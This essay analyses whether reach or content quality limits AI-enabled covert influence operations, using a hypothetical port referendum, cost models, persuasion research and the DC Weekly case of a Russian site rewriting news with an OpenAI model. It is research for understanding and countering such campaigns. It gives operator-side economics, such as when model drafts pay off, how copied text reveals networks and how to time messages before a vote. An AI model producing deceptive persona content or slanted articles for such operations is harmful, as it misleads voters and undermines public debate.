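# Distribution bottlenecks and content quality in AI-enabled influence operations

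## What an influence operation has to do, stage by stage

An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to change a public's beliefs or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write posts and articles for these campaigns cheaply and fluently, but researchers disagree about whether the difficulty of writing ever held the campaigns back. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected the models to let more people run operations, at larger scale and with better text. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review of exposed campaigns for the analytics firm Graphika, found that production had become faster and bigger, but that the content was mostly poor and, judging by engagement figures, reached few real people. Because those campaigns had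 both weak material and small audiences, we can't tell from the review which was the real obstacle without also looking at the other work an operation involves.

### One campaign from start to finish

Suppose a government wants voters in a neighbouring country to reject the lease of a port to a rival navy, in a referendum three months away. The case is invented, but operators have used every method in it.

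The operators first have to decide what the campaign is for. Goldstein and colleagues list three possibilities: activating people who already hold a view, persuading people who don't, and distracting an audience from an unwelcome story. The government might try to get its sympathisers to the polls, turn supporters of the lease against it, or draw attention away from its own threats with something more entertaining. Before language models, officials or a marketing firm they had hired did this planning, often with little feedback and little local knowledge (which towns resent the navy, how a dock worker there talks). Nimmo (2020) notes in *The Breakout Scale* that the traditional way to learn whether opinion has moved is to poll before, during and after a campaign, and that many other things affect opinion on large political subjects at the same time.

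The next stage is writing the content. In 2014–2016 operators often had many bots (automated accounts) post identical text, because producing different words for every account was hard. The repetition exposed the networks. Long articles caused other problems. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, ran a news site called the Inside Syria Media Center under the bylines of journalists who did not exist. The fake journalists began to plagiarise each other, and an editor who had received one of their articles asked about it, got an odd reply and started to investigate. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind Russia's covert social media campaign around the 2016 US election, later hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for. This failed too, when the freelancers looked into the publications.

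Goldstein and colleagues work out when a model beats a human writer. If somebody else has already trained the model, each draft costs next to nothing, and the remaining expense is the person who reads the drafts and throws out the bad ones. Let $L_h$ be the number of posts a person can write in an hour, $L_r$ the number of drafts a person can review in an hour, and $p$ the share of drafts good enough to use. The model is cheaper when

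$$L_r / L_h > 1/p$$

If one in five AI drafts is usable, using a model saves time only when a reviewer can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. Someone who can write ten posts or read a hundred drafts in an hour would finish with twenty usable posts instead of ten. Even the models of 2022 could meet that condition for unsophisticated campaigns, so there is not much left to argue about the writing stage by itself.

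A post also needs an apparent author. The port campaign might post as a retired harbour pilot and a young mother from the port town. Each is a persona, an invented identity with a history and a style, presented through a fake account (one that misrepresents who runs it). People used to play these parts by hand. Internet Research Agency staff posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists and messaged members of both communities directly. Investigators looked for small slips, such as a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. Building a persona mainly takes time. A well-developed one can be more convincing, but a platform can undo the long effort behind it by deleting the account. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that operators who expect deletion may not bother, and may settle for distraction.

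At this point the campaign has posts and accounts but no audience. Distribution is everything it does to get finished content in front of real people. Exposure means a real person seeing a piece of content, so fake accounts viewing each other's posts do not count. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, describes a family of techniques, from bot armies to paid engagement, that make a handful of people look like a crowd. Click farms, for example, hire people to click and like all day. Platforms have tried to counter such techniques. Twitter changed how it calculated trending topics so that bots would count for less. Alexandre Alaphilippe, who runs the non-profit EU DisinfoLab, describes other routes in Brookings' *Adding a ‘D’ to the ABC disinformation framework*. Operators can buy advertisements aimed at narrow groups of voters, pass material through encrypted apps such as WhatsApp,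 or benefit from the platforms' own recommendation systems. Facebook's system promoted the pages of a French white supremacist group, which built up nearly half a million followers.

The campaign can also try placement, which means getting an outlet or person with an existing audience to publish or share the material. For a while, sympathetic publications ran the Inside Syria Media Center's articles as contributed pieces without knowing the center's origin. The scarce resource at this stage is money for advertisements or access to someone else's audience.

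A voter who sees the harbour pilot's post may still not believe it. The political scientist John Zaller separates receiving a message from accepting it, and much of the later dispute is about these two steps. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller (1992) begins with the fact that people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics, and so in what they are exposed to. People receive a message when they are exposed to it and understand it. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, states as axioms that people are likelier to receive messages about an issue the more they engage with it, and that they resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. They accept a message when this resistance does not stop them.

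The share of voters persuaded is the product of the shares who pass each step. If one voter in fifty receives the port message and one in twenty of those accepts it, one voter in a thousand has changed their mind, and doubling either share doubles the result. The steps also work against each other, because people who follow the news closely are more likely to come across the harbour pilot and also more likely to recognise whose side he is on. The campaign has opponents too. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) models citizens who are exposed to two opposing flows of communication, and in a referendum the supporters of the lease are campaigning as well, probably with well-known politicians in front. Zaller built the model for open political argument, so applying it to covert campaigns is an extension, but it suggests that an unknown harbour pilot is at a disadvantage, because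 many people in the model borrow their opinions from political figures they trust.

People then have to act on their beliefs, in this case by voting. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, still defends the core of the model but concedes that his book made too much of the opinions people express in surveys. He is troubled most by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions and then give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate. So a campaign can change what people tell pollsters without changing the election result. Getting people into the street is harder still. In May 2016 Internet Research Agency staff covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, and by Nimmo's account fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other.

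At every stage, the campaign has to avoid removal. By the start of 2023, Meta and Twitter had taken down well over a hundred operations. A model that words every post differently removes one of the most common clues, copied text, but does less to hide how accounts behave. In an example François gives, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019 and said it was acting on the coordinated use of fake accounts, regardless of what they had posted. Some operators hide by staying small, as Iranian agents did when they joined small Israeli WhatsApp groups, but they reach far fewer people that way. Goldstein and colleagues point out that even an exposed campaign can leave people suspicious of genuine sources, which some governments would consider a success.

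### Actors, behaviour and content

Goldstein and colleagues sort these activities under three headings taken from François. The actor is whoever is really behind the campaign. Behaviour covers the techniques, such as bots, fake crowds and paid clicks. Content is what the posts and articles say. The distinction is useful because any one of the three can be genuine while the others are fake. Real activists sometimes use bots, and in the port campaign every claim about the lease could be true even though the people making them do not exist.

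The 2023 forecast covered actors, behaviour and content. More actors would be able to afford operations, and firms that sell influence for hire would gain from automation. Existing tactics would get cheaper and new ones would appear, especially chatbots that argue with one person at a time. Content would read more as if a local had written it and would be harder to spot. Chatbots are hard to classify under these headings because a conversation is both the content and the means of delivering it.

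None of the three headings covers whether anybody sees the material. Alaphilippe proposed adding a "D" for distribution for roughly this reason, arguing that a platform's design determines how far a message can travel on it. Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* instead adds degree and effect. Goldstein and colleagues say elsewhere in the same work that an operator needs a capable model, access to it, a means of spreading the text and an audience that comes to believe it. But their forecasts for actors, behaviour and content are mostly about the cost and quality of production, and a reader could conclude that distribution and belief would follow.

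### How far an operation has spread

Outsiders who discover a live campaign can rarely find out what its operators wanted, let alone whether they got it. Nimmo, who led investigations at Graphika at the time, proposed measuring how the campaign spreads, which is easier to observe. An investigator finds where operators first planted a message, then looks for breakouts, the moments when it spreads into new communities without their help. His Breakout Scale sorts operations into six categories on that basis, and the examples here are also his.

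| Category | How far the message has travelled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish operation in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and fell to zero within a couple of hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several platforms without | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese-government spam network on three platforms, got reactions only from its own accounts |
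| Three | Several platforms, several breakouts | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before the mainstream press picked it up |
| Four | Mainstream media | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake website run by an Iranian operation |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians | The musician Roger Waters repeated the false claim that a Syrian rescue group was fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russian hackers leaked Democratic National Committee emails in 2016, and the committee's chair resigned |

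A category describes an operation at one moment, and operations move both up and down the scale. More importantly, the scale measures spread and doesn't directly measure whether minds changed. Nimmo writes that a higher category "does not necessarily equate to actual impact". For example, a politician may repeat a planted claim in a debate and see colleagues reject it. Hostile coverage in a newspaper still counts as a breakout. The Houston rallies qualify for Category Six despite poor turnout, because the organisers had invited people to bring firearms. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) uses a much stricter standard, defining influence as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. Hardly any investigator of a live operation can meet that standard. So a high category shows that an operation had a chance to persuade a wide public,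 but not that it did, and a low category is decent evidence that an operation had little chance.

### Wide audiences and narrow ones

Winning the port referendum takes a very large audience. Suppose four million people vote and the lease is heading for a win by 51 per cent to 49. A little over 40,000 voters have to switch sides. If one in a hundred people exposed to the campaign switches, the campaign has to reach every voter in the country. Better writing could raise that rate, but the operators would still need an enormous number of real readers. Distraction also needs a wide audience, but the quality of each message matters much less because distraction skips Zaller's second step, acceptance.

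Other aims need almost no audience. An operator who wants to place an article has to deceive one editor, who reads closely and may ask questions. The Inside Syria Media Center got its work in front of an editor, who caught it because of plagiarism and a strange email. Writing was a weak point in placing articles, and a competent language model fixes it.

An operation to harass a dissident has to reach only one person, who may have no easy way to avoid the messages. Alternatively, the operator can try to cut off that person's access to a platform. A network supporting the Tanzanian government, which Twitter removed in 2021, filed false copyright complaints against activists' accounts. It did not need to persuade the public. A model that can write many differently worded threats or complaints makes this work easier immediately.

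*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek virality, but not those that don't need wide exposure. The paper quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which in April 2025 reported a commercial service that used Claude to run fake personas for clients. Anthropic thought such operations should be measured by how well their personas build relationships and fit into a community. An operation could score in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale and still do what its client wanted.

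Sometimes the audience that matters most is the client paying for the operation. Former employees described the Internet Research Agency as obsessed with its numbers, including posts and comments per day, likes, and retweets, according to Nimmo. Goldstein and colleagues, citing Thomas Rid's work on the history of disinformation, note that intelligence agencies have inflated the impact of their own operations for bureaucratic gain. If the client behind the port campaign counts posts, a language model can produce as many as the contract requires, whether or not any voter sees them.

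## What it means to say that reach is the bottleneck

If the client behind the port campaign wants votes rather than post counts, its success depends on three quantities. The first is reach, the number of different real people exposed to the campaign. The second is persuasive effect, the average change in belief or behaviour that exposure causes, compared with people who saw nothing. The third is the share of that change that remains when people act on it, here on referendum day.

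$$\text{total effect} = \text{people reached} \times \text{persuasive effect per person} \times \text{share that lasts}$$

Suppose the campaign reaches 200,000 voters and turns 2% of them against the lease, but three quarters of those converts change their minds again before the vote. The campaign has moved 200,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 1,000 votes, and it needed a little over 40,000. It would have moved 2,000 votes if it had doubled any one of the three factors, by reaching 400,000 voters, converting 4% of those it reached, or keeping half of its converts.

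As with Zaller's two steps, doubling any factor doubles the total, so the formula gives no reason to think reach matters more than writing. A campaign achieves nothing if it reaches nobody or persuades nobody. Ranking the factors requires facts from outside the formula about how widely each one varies in practice and how hard it is to change.

The share of the effect that lasts gets the least attention. In *How Quickly We Forget*, a study of American election advertising, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) note that scholars seldom test how long the effects of mass communication last and typically find rapid decay when they do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue with survey participants about British policy and contacted them again five to ten months later. The average shift had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points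 to 1.9, or about a seventh. An operator with a fixed date can increase the share that lasts until then by starting later. If the effect halved every week, a message sent three weeks before a vote would retain an eighth of its effect on voting day, while one sent a week before would retain half. The later start would quadruple the remaining effect with the same posts and readers, but it would leave less time to rebuild if a platform deleted the accounts.

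Even somebody who knows the total effect can't work backwards to the factors without knowing the reach. *Blameocracy* (2025), a paper about blame in political rhetoric, shows how much depends on this. It uses a formula from DellaVigna and Gentzkow for the persuasion rate $f$, the share of people persuaded among those who saw a message and were still open to persuasion:

$$f = \frac{\Delta y}{r \, \Delta e \, (1 - y_0)}$$

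Here $\Delta y$ is the difference between the treated and untreated groups in the share of people who act (in this paper, by donating), and $\Delta e$ is the difference in their exposure. The reach parameter $r$ scales that exposure down if the message got to fewer people than it could have. The term $1 - y_0$ accounts for the share $y_0$ who would have acted anyway. The same donation data give a persuasion rate of 0.94 per cent with $r$ at 1 and about 9.45 per cent with $r$ at 0.1. Likewise, a campaign that moved a thousand votes may have persuaded a tiny share of a huge audience or a large share of a small one.

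### Tappin's argument from variation

Ben Tappin, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, makes the case for reach in a 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. He accepts that exposure and persuasiveness both matter in principle, but argues that real audiences differ in size much more than real messages differ in persuasiveness. The most widely seen posts can have an audience tens or even hundreds of times larger than an ordinary post's, whereas even a very good message seldom beats an average one by anything like that margin. So an average message with a very large audience will generally have more effect than an excellent message with an ordinary audience.

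Suppose a typical post reaches 1,000 people and persuades 1% of them, or ten people. A post three times as persuasive with the same audience persuades 30, while a post of average persuasiveness that reaches 100,000 people persuades 1,000. Reach matters more in this example only because it varies a hundredfold while persuasiveness varies threefold. If every post from a network of fake accounts gets between 10 and 30 views, reach also varies only threefold within that network, and a threefold difference in persuasiveness matters just as much.

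Decent evidence suggests that messages vary little in persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message-design choices, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The typical difference between the options was a correlation of about 0.10, so the choice accounts for about one per cent of the variation in how far people were persuaded. Choosing the option that does better on average did not consistently help. The political scientist Alexander Coppock (2025) gives a similar summary of his field in *Notes on attention*. He says that people exposed to a message move towards it by small amounts that don't differ much between people or messages, though he excludes messages that tell people where their own group stands.

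I think small differences in persuasiveness still matter, because the formula multiplies persuasiveness by exposure. A message that persuades three people in a hundred rather than one triples the total for the same exposure. But a threefold gap is still much smaller than the hundredfold gaps in exposure. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems were the most persuasive group tested, and they were nearly three times as persuasive as the least persuasive group, untrained members of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues repeat the point about exposure in their discussion, but Tappin is a co-author, so this isn't independent support.

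Older evidence that exposure separates success from failure comes from public health. Hornik (2002), in *Exposure*, looked at campaigns that had failed despite competent planning. In the COMMIT trial, the US National Cancer Institute matched eleven pairs of cities and, in one city of each pair, ran a four-year campaign to get heavy smokers to quit, at about $900,000 per city. About 18 per cent quit in both groups of cities. On a 45-point index of how much anti-smoking activity residents recalled, the campaign cities averaged 15.2 and the others 14.9. The campaign had hardly increased what people saw, so the result is very weak evidence about whether its messages were any good. Hornik also tallied 16 evaluations of child health programmes in developing countries. Seven of the nine with high media exposure succeeded, compared with two of the seven with low exposure, both of which had health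 workers visiting people in person.

These comparisons are suggestive, but nobody assigned exposure at random. A city with energetic organisers might get more publicity and also help more smokers quit in other ways. Hornik himself concludes that exposure looks necessary but is not guaranteed to be sufficient. His cases are also hard to apply to influence operations because, as he points out, serious people who understood messaging well designed the failed programmes. Persuasiveness may vary little among competent messages but still be close to zero for a post in broken English from an account with a stolen photograph. For an operator producing such posts, ordinary prose could be an enormous improvement.

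Variation in reach also doesn't show how much reach an operator could gain. Some of the content with the largest audiences comes from celebrities and established media, and some of it was lucky, neither of which an operator can choose to be. The essay's comparison explains why some content has more impact, but we also need prices to tell an operator where to spend money.

### Three claims that share a word

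In a factory, the bottleneck is the slowest machine, and speeding up any other machine adds nothing to output. Part of an influence operation works the same way. Suppose ten fake accounts can each post 20 times a day without attracting attention, but the staff write only 50 drafts a day, so drafts are the limit. A language model that writes 5,000 drafts a day raises output to 200 posts, and the other 4,800 drafts are useless until the operators get more accounts. The number of posts is limited by either drafts or accounts, whichever allows fewer, whereas persuasiveness multiplies the effect of every post, so the benefits of more content and better content have to be assessed separately.

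People use the word much more loosely than that. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs*, a newsletter article, has information passing through "many bottlenecks" and observes that operators often struggle more to get content in front of people than to make it. Hackenburg and colleagues apply the word to the shortage of human workers to run scams and personalised campaigns. The statement that reach is the bottleneck could mean at least three things:

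- **A hard ceiling.** The campaign cannot reach any more people, whatever it spends.
- **A cost share.** Most of the campaign's money goes on reaching people.
- **A marginal claim.** The next dollar would do more if the campaign spent it on reach than on anything else.

The bottleneck, as defined here, is the stage of a campaign whose improvement would most increase the campaign's total effect for a given outlay. Only the marginal claim matches this definition, and it can be false even when either of the other two claims is true.

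A hard ceiling on reach makes content *more* worth improving, compared with the alternatives. Suppose the platform refuses the port campaign's advertisements and limits its accounts to 50,000 real readers. Another dollar spent on reach now buys nothing, so the campaign should spend it on better writing or better timing. The ceiling also puts an upper limit on the damage. To get 40,000 votes, the campaign would have to convert four in every five readers and keep all of them. Hornik advises health campaigns that have no way to gain exposure to pick a narrower audience or an aim that needs little exposure, and a covert operator could follow the same advice.

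The cost share can make reach look like more or less of a bottleneck than it is. A campaign might spend $90,000 of its $100,000 on advertisements and have already reached nearly everyone it could. Hornik's example of a failed campaign against domestic violence in Philadelphia is partly like this, since almost 80 per cent of respondents recalled seeing a television advertisement on the subject before the campaign began. More spending could show people more advertisements, but it could add at most about a fifth of the public to those who had seen one. Conversely, a government with many salaried writers and no advertising budget spends almost everything on content, but its first few thousand dollars of advertising might do more than another year of writing.

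The cost share helps estimate what a campaign saves when content becomes free. Moving the money spent on writing to advertisements raises advertising spending by about 11 per cent if writing took 10 per cent of the budget, and doubles it if writing took half.

Testing the marginal claim requires knowing what each improvement costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the port campaign has $10,000 left. It could spend the money on advertisements, which reach a new voter for 50 cents, and so reach 20,000 more people. Or it could spend the same money on a local editor, who would raise the persuasive effect by a quarter, from 2 in a hundred to 2.5.

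| People already reached | Votes gained by buying advertisements | Votes gained by hiring the editor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 80,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 200,000 | 100 | 250 |

Advertisements add the same number of votes whatever the size of the existing audience, while better writing improves the campaign's effect on everybody who reads it. Hiring the editor is the better choice when

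$$R > \frac{B}{c \times g}$$

where $R$ is the existing reach, $B$ the money available, $c$ the cost of reaching one more person and $g$ the proportional gain in persuasive effect. At these prices the threshold is 80,000 people. Reach is the bottleneck for a campaign with a small audience and writing is the bottleneck for one with a large audience, even though both face identical prices. Most of the exposed campaigns in the Graphika review had few real readers, which puts them on the side where reach matters more, unless their prices were very different from these.

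Now suppose a language model does the editor's work for free. The campaign gets the 25 per cent improvement and spends the whole $10,000 on advertisements. Reach is its bottleneck in the marginal sense, because the next dollar has the most effect when spent on reach, but AI has still made the campaign a quarter more effective. Sceptics therefore can't show that AI adds little just by showing that reach is the bottleneck. They also need to show that $g$ is small.

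Which constraint matters most also depends on the operator. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, expects AI to help mainly by easing limits on production and monitoring for actors with less capacity, while lasting changes in opinion at scale remain difficult. A model can supply drafts that a group lacks because none of its members can write the target language, whereas an intelligence service with hundreds of writers already has enough drafts and will mostly save on wages.

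### When one factor changes another

The formula is true by definition if the persuasive effect is the average effect on the people who saw the material. It becomes unreliable when someone uses it to predict what happens if one factor changes and assumes that the others stay the same.

Content can change reach, most obviously through sharing. Suppose a campaign shows a post to 10,000 people, and every 100 readers bring in 50 new ones, who share it at the same rate. The post ends up with 20,000 readers. If a livelier version brings in 80 new readers per 100, it ends up with 50,000. In general, an initial audience $R_0$ grows to $R_0/(1-k)$, where $k < 1$ is the average number of new readers each reader brings in. The closer $k$ is to one, the more a small increase in $k$ enlarges the final audience. This complicates Tappin's argument, because some of the huge variation in exposure may itself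 come from differences in content.

Researchers know much less about what attracts attention than about what persuades. As Coppock explains, the standard survey experiment uses forced exposure, in which researchers require or pay participants to read, watch or chat. A real campaign would have to win that attention. Other experiments give people a mock feed or a board of headlines and record what they choose. In an experiment by Andrew Trexler that Coppock describes, headlines built on conflict or clickbait attracted people who follow politics closely but put off people who don't. A campaign that used such headlines would gain readers from the first group and lose readers from the second, changing both its reach and its average persuasive effect.

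Producing more content can also increase reach. Coppock cites two headline-board studies in which people shown more material from one side read more of it. He infers that a campaign that puts out a large volume of content will get more people to see its message. Covert operators can't rely on this, because the experimenters controlled what went on the board, whereas what appears in a feed depends on the platform's ranking system. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat volume and distribution as entirely separate.

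The qualities that make people share something may not be the ones that change minds. Swayable's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* tests whether engagement on social media correlates with persuasiveness, and the title suggests the link is weak. Swayable sells persuasion tests to campaigns, so it benefits from that conclusion. If that conclusion is right, an operator who optimises for sharing gets a bigger audience but not a more persuasive message.

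Reach depends on quality more abruptly when an operation needs an editor to accept its article. A slight improvement can bring the article up to the editor's standard and take its audience from none of the outlet's readers to all of them. Some covert operations have got articles past editors, and for them modestly better prose could be worth more than any advertising they could afford.

Reach can also change how persuasive a campaign is. People tend to click on material they already find agreeable, so a campaign's first readers may be the easiest to persuade. If the port campaign converts 3 per cent of its first 100,000 readers and 1 per cent of the next 300,000, quadrupling its reach only doubles its converts, from 3,000 to 6,000. But later readers could instead be easier to persuade, because people who already agree have little room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead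 over human persuaders was larger among participants who began less favourable to the position, and that 48 per cent of initial opponents who talked to an AI ended up supporting the position. However, those opponents had agreed to a paid conversation, and people who see a stranger's post have no such reason to keep reading.

The simple model has no term for showing the same people more messages, which is different from reaching more people. Hornik suggests that repetition might help by giving people more chances to learn the message, making a belief weigh more in their decisions, and creating the impression that society expects a certain behaviour. But the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports a study in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Participants who were well disposed to scientific authority became more likely to support action,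 while those who were ill disposed to it found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support action. For an audience like the second group, the persuasive effect is negative and extra exposure hurts the campaign.

The most persuasive formats may also be the hardest to deliver. LSE, reporting on an earlier chatbot study that Tappin co-led, notes that the chatbots work through sustained engagement with information-dense arguments, which may be difficult to get outside the laboratory. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. Suppose a chat converts 10% of the people who take part and a post converts 0.1% of the people who see it. If an operator can show a post to 100,000 people but only 500 of them will stay for a chat, the post converts 100 people and the chats convert 50. The chats would convert more people than the post if more than 1,000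 stayed.

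## The argument that cheap content adds little

Whether an operator relies on chats that few people will sit through or on posts that persuade hardly anyone, cheaper writing does not remove the obstacle. Several researchers have built a general argument around this, with four premises and a conclusion:

1. False and slanted content was already plentiful and cheap.
2. People have a fixed amount of attention, so more content competes for the same hours.
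3. Most people see little of this content, and those who see a lot of it mostly agree with it already.
4. Changing minds on a large scale is hard, whatever tools a campaign uses.
5. So cheaper writing changes little.

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) defended all four premises and concluded that fears about generative AI were overblown. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argued that AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities", because the bottleneck had always been distribution. In *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023), the security specialist Bruce Schneier agreed that "the hard part is distribution", since a propagandist needs fake accounts to post the material and more of them to boost it. But he did not conclude that the fears were overblown, and he expected lower costs to draw more countries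 and more domestic groups into influence operations.

Later work has mostly made the same argument. Simon and Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders thought so too, according to *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*. The absence of large effects in 2024 is modest evidence, though, because it doesn't show which premise explains it, or whether operators had just not learned to use the tools yet. In May 2026 the political scientists Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez restated the case in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They predict that AI will reinforce people's existing exposure patterns more than transform them, and that most people will continue to consume little political news.

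Most of these authors write about misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims from anybody, whereas the claims in an influence operation can all be true. Figures on how little misinformation people read therefore don't directly measure how many covert posts they see. Simon, Altay and Mercier limit their argument to posts and articles, and set aside chatbots that befriend people and then feed them false claims, an idea they considered entirely speculative in 2023.

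### What a model saves on writing

The claim that content was already cheap needs a price. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated what a propagandist pays for short social media posts with and without a language model, using these inputs:

| Input | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage, $w$ | $1.41 to $9.53 | Job adverts and press reports on Russian operations |
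| Posts a person writes per hour, $L$ | 5 to 25 | Output that Russian operations expected of their staff |
| How many times faster reviewing is than writing, $\alpha$ | 2 to 10 | Studies of programmers using AI suggestions |
| Computing cost per draft, $IC$ | 0.06 to 2.4 cents | AI companies' prices in 2023, with an allowance for operators who run their own model |

Without a model, a post costs $w/L$, which averages 44 cents. With one, a person reviews drafts instead of writing, and only a share $p$ of the drafts is usable. The model is cheaper when

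$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\frac{1}{p} < \frac{w}{L}$$

Because computing costs so little, this is nearly Goldstein and colleagues' rule for when reviewing is better than writing, with prices added. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, someone earning $5.47 an hour can write 15 posts or review 90 drafts in that time. A post written by hand therefore costs about 36 cents, while a reviewed one costs just under 10 cents if three quarters of the drafts are usable.

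Musser ran the calculation on 10,000 random combinations of the inputs. On average, a model began to save money once about 25 per cent of its drafts were usable. The 95 per cent interval ran from 12 to 51 per cent, and nearly all of that uncertainty came from how much faster people can review posts than write them. If 75 per cent of drafts were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or just over two thirds of its writing costs, though the interval for that saving runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

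Ten million posts is a realistic number for some governments. Musser estimates from Twitter's data releases that the accounts linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted more than that by the end of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This is good evidence that slanted content was already plentiful, although some of it was very crude. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts, for instance, were Quran verses posted automatically.

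A language model saves a large share of the cost of writing, but that cost is small to begin with. At 44 cents each, 10 million posts cost $4.4 million to write, so even free writing would save no more than that. Musser estimates only the cost of writing, and says that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. Press reports put the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget at about $10 million, half of it in cash that probably went to salaries. If all of that half had paid for writing, a two-thirds saving would have freed about a third of the budget, enough to expand all the agency's work by half. The true figure must be lower, because staff also ran the accounts. For an operation like this one, the model is therefore worth something like a moderate budget increase.

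Better models have probably brought costs closer to those in Musser's other scenario, in which nobody reviews the drafts and a post costs a cent or two at most. He thought few operators would choose that in 2023 unless they only wanted to distract people. But an operator still can't save more than 44 cents on a 44-cent post.

### Operators who were short of writers

Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect a greater supply of misinformation to matter only if people wanted misinformation they couldn't find, or if the supply had been limited. They see no evidence for either, but their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they can't rule out a larger harmful effect elsewhere.

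Suitable content could easily be scarce in some languages. Few of the slanted articles online argue against a particular port lease in the language of the people voting on it. Errors in that language can give the operators away, and Musser notes that countries whose propagandists make many errors may also have to settle for volume because they can't build believable personas. A language model rarely makes these mistakes, although it can still miss how a particular community talks. Its fluency would let such a country run campaigns that depend on believable personas. Musser's figures leave out this benefit because they cover cost and not quality. They also come almost entirely from Russian operations, so we can learn little from them about a campaign in a small language.

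Small organisations are short of writers too. At its height, the Internet Research Agency's US election campaign had a team of 400 people and published nearly 1,000 pieces of content a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025). Unlike a state, a local party or a marketing firm usually can't pay a team that size.

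States save more money with generative AI than small groups do. Musser's estimate is about 30 cents saved per post, so a government that posts 10 million times saves $3 million, while a group that posts 10,000 times saves $3,000. But the small group can now run a campaign it could not have staffed, which fits the forecast in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Shawn Eib, who leads investigations at the detection firm Alethea, says that generative AI has cut the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services. Alethea sells protection against those services, so it has an interest in the threat looking large, but the claim is plausible. More such firms would also help states indirectly, because states hire them. Musser cites public contracts worth at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020.

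A new firm with a good model but no established accounts can produce fluent posts, but few people will read them. The argument that cheap content adds little doesn't apply, however, to a domestic group that already has real followers but nobody with the time or skill to write for them. A shortage of content was holding that group back.

### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet, with fictional journalists and an off-the-shelf design. It belonged to a Russian operation that planted false stories on obscure sites and then spread them through other channels. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) had already collected nearly everything it published, and in *Generative propaganda* they analysed the 22,889 articles it ran between April and November 2023.

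Until 20 September the site copied stories almost word for word, largely from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit. From then on it used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by accident, including one about the article's cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

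After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. It also covered a wider range of subjects, partly because the model could translate Russian state media into English. To test whether quality had fallen, Wack and colleagues took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and had 880 American adults read and rate them. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

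This is the best evidence against the view that AI has nothing to offer an operator with plenty of content. DC Weekly already got its articles free by copying them, which costs even less than running a model, yet its production changed a great deal with AI. Copying had restricted the site to outlets that already had the right slant, and anyone who searched for a sentence could find the original. With a model, the site could take an ordinary news story and add the slant itself. The operators also used the model to score stories for importance, which may have saved them time in choosing what to run. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else at the operation changed at the same time. The survey comparison is a harder test of the AI articles than it may seem, because the earlier articles were written by other outlets' journalists, so the model was keeping up with human partisan journalism.

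Wack and colleagues counted DC Weekly's articles but did not measure its readership. They found that persuasiveness held steady under forced exposure, but the total effect also depends on how many people the articles reached. If the site had 5,000 readers a day both before and after the switch to AI, publishing 2.4 times as much would only have spread the same number of readers over more pages.

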